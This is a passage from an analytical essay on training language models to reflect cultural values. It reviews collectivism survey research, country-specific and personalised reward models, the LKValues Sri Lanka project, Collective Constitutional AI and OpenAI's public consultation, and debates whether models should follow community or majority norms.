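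Another bias fits those answers better. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports that a tendency to describe oneself in a favourable light strongly affected how Americans rated their own personalities and distorted comparisons with Japan. If Americans think it sounds bad to care only about winning and good to put relationships first, this tendency would move both answers in the direction that Talhelm and colleagues found, whatever Americans actually prioritise.

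### Warmth and duty

Talhelm acknowledges evidence for reference-group effects but considers them secondary. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), an article for Research Communities by Springer Nature, he and his co-authors argue that psychologists studying collectivism conflated general warmth towards people with what he and his co-authors call responsibilism, meaning practical duties in close relationships.

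*New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a ResponseSource press release, describes a new questionnaire about duties, such as whether families should care for ageing parents at home. Researchers gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. Scores were highest in Africa and South Asia and lowest in North America, Europe and Australia, with East Asia in between but closer to the top. The scores also predicted behaviour better than older scales did, including how many people live alone and whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers.

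These results weaken both readings in their simple form. The psychologists were right to expect stronger obligations to family in East Asia, but they seem to have been wrong to assume that people with strong duties to their families would also be warm and uncompetitive. The new questionnaire also asks people how far they agree with statements, so such ratings can reveal large cultural differences. They may work better for a definite duty, such as where a parent should live, because people can answer without comparing themselves with their neighbours.

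Answers to the statements about winning and relationships don't show what the respondent was trying to achieve. A student whose parents have paid for years of tutoring may feel a duty to the family to get into a good university, and so agree that winning is everything. The same student may deny that relationships matter more than accomplishments, since the accomplishment is for the parents. Researchers who counted both answers as signs of individualism would get this student's priorities backwards.

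Asking people to rank values in a specific conflict, as Re3Culture does, could help settle the matter. Researchers could ask Chinese and American participants whether to miss an important competition to look after a sick parent, then have them rank the same list of values and explain their rankings. Each person would then weigh winning against a duty to their parent, instead of comparing their own competitiveness with that of the people around them.

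## Ways of building cultural priorities into training

Developers could train a model on explicit rankings of values, like those in Re3Culture. Recent attempts to align models with particular communities have mostly relied instead on chatbot ratings sorted by country, survey answers, and principles that members of the public wrote or voted on. Developers can learn more from these sources about whom a model should listen to than about which value should come first when two conflict.

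### A reward model for each country

PRISM records where each participant lives, so researchers can train a separate reward model on each country's ratings. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It left out the US and the UK because it treated opinions there as the majority's.

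Many of a country's ratings reflect tastes that people share everywhere, such as a liking for clear answers. To find the distinctive ones, the method compares each rating with the scores of a "global" reward model, an existing public model trained on broad preference data. Filtering discards most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the rater. Weighting then reduces the influence of the pairs on which they disagree most. If $y_+$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_-$ is the other, the pair's weight in training is

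$$W = \min\left(e^{\,(r_{\text{glo}}(y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(y_-))/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

where $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's reward and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls (it is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF). At $\beta = 1$, a comparison counts for 37% of its normal weight if the global model scores the rater's choice one point below the alternative, and for 5% if the gap is three points.

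Oh and colleagues argue that a strong disagreement is more likely to come from careless rating, and that learning from it could give the model extreme views. But it could also reflect a strong cultural priority. If the global model greatly preferred the answer telling the son to take the job abroad, a Mexican rater who chose "talk to your father first" would have almost no influence.

The researchers tested how often each reward model predicted which answer people in the country preferred. They started from a small OpenAssistant model and a larger one from the Tülu 3 project, which they also used as the global models. The figures are averages over the seven countries. "Disputed pairs" are those on which the global model disagreed with the rater.

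| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0%, by definition | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

The best version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on the small model and by 0.1 on the larger one. The abstract reports a gain of "up to 7 points", which matches the result for Mexico alone, under settings that gained 0.6 points on average. A country's test set could also be as small as three or four people, because a country needed only a little over 20 participants to qualify and 15% of them went into the test set.

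In a second test, on the GlobalOpinionQA survey questions, the average similarity between the reward models' scores and people's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. But the test covered only four countries, which the researchers chose because the method had done best there on PRISM, and the score fell slightly in one of them, Australia. The researchers compared the method with the untrained global model and a rival method, so the test doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved.

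Oh and colleagues call the disputed pairs "true country-specific" preferences but caution against taking the name literally. The pairs are defined only by disagreement with a global reward model, and the researchers say that identifying authentic cultural values would require ethnographic work. A pair can also be disputed because the rater guessed or the global model is poor. The OpenAssistant model mispredicted 41% of all pairs. If 30% of all ratings were guesses, guesses would make up about 36% of the disputed pairs, so filtering for them would slightly increase the share of noise. In the examples the researchers examined, the pairs that the method emphasised often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation. Those may be real differences in taste between countries, but they provide little evidence about priorities such as family or religion.

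Each country still gets a single reward, which pools the preferences of Chileans who disagree with one another, just as a single global reward pooled those of people across countries. The data are also in English, which excludes most people in Chile and Mexico.

### A reward for each person

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and proposes fitting the model to each user. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled judgments serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that a person with minority preferences on formality, length and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

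It is a position paper and reports no new experiments, but it describes several ways of doing this. Developers can put a summary of the user's preferences into the prompt, train a small add-on to the model for each user, or split the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the user:

$$r_u(x,y) = r_{\text{shared}}(x,y) + d_u(x,y)$$

Here $d_u$ is user $u$'s departure from the common standard. One existing system serves thousands of such add-ons from a single graphics processor, so cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

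Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text generation. That is good evidence that a model can learn how someone writes. Learning how someone weighs a parent's wishes against their own is harder, since most users will seldom ask about it. Suppose a user picks cautious family advice over bolder advice 60% of the time. After 20 choices, there is a 13% chance that the user has picked the bolder advice more often, and a 12% chance of a tie. Until the model has enough data, it has to rely on the shared reward, so its advice still depends on whose judgments trained that reward.

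Personal rewards remove one of the worst effects of pooling. A religious user and a secular user who are both grieving could each get the reply they want, without the trade-off between groups that MaxMin-RLHF requires. But the model can learn only from answers it has offered, so users may still need a wider range of answers before their choices reveal anything about their values.

### Forty values for Sri Lanka

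Other projects start from surveys. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) set out to train models on the values of Sri Lanka, where most people speak Sinhala or Tamil. They drew up 51 candidate values from international questionnaires and chatbot suggestions, then asked online volunteers 41 questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They collected 205 responses in 30 days and kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed.

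Respect for elders scored highest at 97%, followed by family at 93%. Peace (32%), democracy (11%) and anti-corruption (8%) didn't make the list. The researchers caution that low scores may come from how they turned each value into questions, so the anti-corruption score doesn't necessarily mean that Sri Lankans don't mind corruption. Many people called political freedom not very important when asked about it directly, but people supported it more strongly when the researchers described a situation involving it. A developer who ignored this caution could train a model on the effects of survey wording instead of people's priorities.

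The cut-off is also fragile. Equality stayed in with 52.5% and community dropped out with 46.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, at an unusually low confidence level of 85%, and those margins don't account for the respondents being volunteers.

The team then used GPT-5-Mini to find news reports that illustrated the 40 values and turn them into about 150,000 short scenarios. Each scenario came with a value and an explanation of how it supported that value. The reports came from English-language news sources, and Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. The team fine-tuned three base models on most of these examples, together with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

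To test the models, they wrote 1,000 questions with two statements each. The models had to mark the first, the second, both or neither as justifiable. Some base models often failed to give a valid answer, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The last two columns below correct for this, assuming invalid answers counted as wrong.

| Model and type of fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Before, valid answers only | After, valid answers only |
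|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters | 61% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, small add-on | 61% | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small add-on | 65% | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, small add-on | 73% | 57% | 73% | 57% |

Learning to answer in the right format accounted for about half of the largest gain and all of the 9B model's gain. Aya got worse, which Muthugala and colleagues attribute to training settings that did not suit it. The general Sinhala instructions may also have helped, since the published results don't separate their effect from that of the value scenarios. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95% without any of this training.

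Telling the models to judge by Sri Lankan values rather than universal ones also made little difference. The researchers accept that most of the 40 values are common everywhere, and say that the test measures whether models can apply them in Sri Lankan settings. That skill is useful, but it is different from knowing Sri Lankans' priorities. Family (93%) and independence (83%) are both on the list, and every training scenario supports the value attached to it, so a model could not learn from the data which of the two to favour when a father wants his son at home.

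### Closer to the average, further from the people

*Aligned but Flattened*, by Zhang and colleagues, examines fine-tuning models on people's survey answers. This training brought six small models closer to individual respondents in 14 countries, but made the models' answers for different countries much more alike.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 20 respondents per country. Each prompt described a person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. On average, real respondents used 3.61 different options per question. The models used between 2.06 and 2.66 before fine-tuning and between 1.06 and 1.71 afterwards, so some of them ended up giving nearly everyone the same answer. With so few respondents, the models may have learned no reliable link between a person's profile and their opinions, and defaulted to whichever answer was usually right.

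The fine-tuned models didn't always give the majority's answer. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of respondents answered "somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was a cautious choice, close to most people's answers on the scale. But because most respondents chose "somewhat", always giving that answer would have scored better by the study's own measure than the compromise the models had apparently learned.

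Alignment and diversity don't inherently conflict, although the study calls this a trade-off between them. A model that reproduced every respondent's answer would have perfect alignment and exactly the diversity of the human sample. Among the fine-tuned models, those that matched people better were not significantly less diverse. The loss of diversity seems to come from this kind of training, and the researchers did not test DPO or other preference methods. Their main diversity score also compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure how much disagreement within a country the models lost.

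A developer who checks only the overall score can miss a decline for some groups. Even though the overall score rose, agreement for one Nigerian profile fell in every family of models, and in the Qwen models it dropped from 52 to 38 out of 100.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained models on simulated conversations to avoid training on survey answers. They had a large Llama model play both characters in everyday scenes, such as a talk between a senior researcher and a mentee, and adapted the scenes to different cultures. They then trained seven smaller models on the conversations and on notes about what each speaker intended. Six of the seven moved closer to the World Values Survey answers of people in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the UK. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average divergence fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but for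 Mistral 7B it hardly changed. The method teaches models how to behave in a situation, which is closer to what users need than survey answers are. But the models learn from a language model's imitation of how Chinese or Mexican people talk. The prompts described each culture by its position on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, so any stereotype in those descriptions passes into the training data.

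### Principles from a thousand Americans

Written principles let people state what they want from a model instead of revealing it through ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked the American public for such principles and trained a model on them.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

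Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and found two. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Group-aware consensus scores a statement by multiplying the shares of each group that support it, and the cut-off was 0.723. A statement could pass with the support of about 85% of each group, or of everyone in one group and about 72% of the other. Multiplying protects the smaller group from principles it rejects, but gives it no way to secure a principle that it cares about and others don't. If everyone in one group thought the model should respect religious duties and 60% of the other group agreed, the statement would score 0.60 and fail. The rule therefore drops many of the statements on which the groups' priorities differ.

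The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored about the same on mathematics and language tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This controlled comparison is better evidence that public input changed a model than most studies of raters offer. Both models still learned helpfulness from the same earlier human comparisons, so the public's principles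 supplemented the raters' judgments without replacing them.

Surprisingly, the public's model gave answers two to three points less similar to those of every political group on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. In a survey comparison, this would look like a failure to represent Americans, but participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so the model was arguably doing what they wanted.

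The project did not rank the principles by importance. The researchers considered using each principle more or less often in training depending on its support, but they weighted them all equally. They acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, and they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Merging similar statements also removed a rough sign of importance, since an idea that many people submit separately may be one that many people care about. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, kept such repetition, using the word "harmless" six times.

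### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it consulted about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US. All could read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI had three of the four answers written to cover different realistic opinions, which gave participants more to choose from than ordinary preference data does.

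GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. If the model and the participants both like clear, friendly answers, they can agree even if the Spec has no effect. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining 20% was scattered across participants or came from the same people every time.

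Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt after an internal review. One change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI set aside proposals in two areas for practical reasons. It also says that public proposals are less likely to succeed the higher they reach in its hierarchy of instructions, which has its own platform rules at the top.

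OpenAI has reasons for keeping the final decision. For example, a participant who judges one political message can't see the risk of someone producing a million of them. But participants had no authority and only supplied evidence, in Coyne's terms, because they suggested changes while OpenAI ranked the principles. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation and never weighed one principle against another. It also did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

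### Should a model follow its community?

These projects assume that a model should follow people's preferences, and there is a serious case for this. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) considers public input crucial because generative AI will affect how people work and communicate on a huge scale. Huang and colleagues add that people who suffer a harm are well placed to recognise it. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who disagree with a result may still accept it if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Refusing to consult a community does not make a model neutral, because the developer and whoever produced the training data then make the decision instead.

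This argument is strongest when a model describes a community. When a Canadian pupil asks what matters to Sri Lankans, the pupil's preferences are irrelevant, and Sri Lankans have an obvious claim to be heard. Even here, a community's wishes can't settle questions of fact, such as whether a massacre took place.

Advice to members of the community is harder, and one objection is that "the community" usually means a national average. LKValues surveyed people in Tamil but produced no training data in Tamil. Of its 205 respondents, 162 were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small minority of partly European descent. Oh and colleagues warn that treating a country as a single culture can obscure its minorities. Surveying smaller groups helps, but every group has its own dissenters, and the samples soon become too small to rely on.

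Another approach is to stop looking for one answer per group. Oh and colleagues cite three kinds of pluralism from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). A model can present a range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view on request, or give each view as often as people hold it. Matching the proportions makes sense when a model simulates a survey. It would be a poor way to advise the son with the job offer, because the advice he got would depend on chance. Whatever the local majority thinks, a model would help him more by explaining what his relatives may expect and why some people in his position leave anyway.

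### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a woman wants to work abroad, and most raters in her country think she needs her father's permission. A reward model trained on a perfectly representative sample would teach the assistant to tell her to obey him. Better data would only make the model more certain, so the problem is not bad measurement. Critics conclude that some norms should not guide a model's advice, however many people hold them.

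Defenders of community choice can reply that outsiders have often called other people's customs unjust out of ignorance, and that American developers are poorly placed to judge. They can add that the daughter needs to know what her family is likely to expect. But the model can meet that need by describing the norm accurately, without endorsing it.

A technical safeguard won't be enough to stop cultural training from entrenching harmful views. The weighting by Oh and colleagues is meant to do this, but it measures only how far a preference is from the global model's. An unjust norm and a harmless but unusual mourning custom could be equally far away. If the global model shared the injustice, the method would not reduce the norm's weight at all.

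A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values may not be comparable on a common scale. If so, the question of how much independence a person would trade for a given amount of respect has no answer, and a cultural priority is not always a fixed weight. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

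The American experiment gives this proposal some support, since participants wanted an assistant that did not repeat their own opinions. But the proposal still requires public input. A developer would ask Filipinos how a good adviser should treat a father's wishes, rather than whether a son should obey his father. People could disagree about that too, and someone would have to combine their answers.

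### Personalisation within limits

Gârbacea's answer to both the minority and the unjust majority is to let individuals decide for themselves within limits that apply to everyone:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely to the user | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable people |
| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to others |

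The principle behind the table is that users may decide matters that mainly affect themselves. A daughter who wants to work abroad would no longer get advice that follows her neighbours' opinions, and one who wants to honour her father's wishes could get help with that. Gârbacea would also let users see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them.

Cultural priorities mostly fall into the middle row, where the framework gives the least guidance on what the model should do. Family decisions rarely affect only one person. If the son leaves, his father may have to close the shop, and it is unclear whether that counts as a harm to someone else or as part of the son's own life. Communities disagree about which it is, so a rule that treats the choice as the son's alone favors independence over family duty.

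Gârbacea discusses the danger that personalised models will exploit information about users, or make them so comfortable with their present values that they never reconsider them. A young man who once said he valued independence, for example, might hear less and less about his family's point of view. Pooled training can also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed remedy is to keep exposing users to other views, even when they haven't asked for them.

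Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation, with a right to challenge the results, as in legal systems that make rules for people with different values. But legal systems mostly govern one country each, while a single model may be used in nearly every country. If each country set its own limits, a majority could write the father's permission into them. If the same limits applied everywhere, the daughter would be safer, but people in most countries would live under rules that others had largely written.
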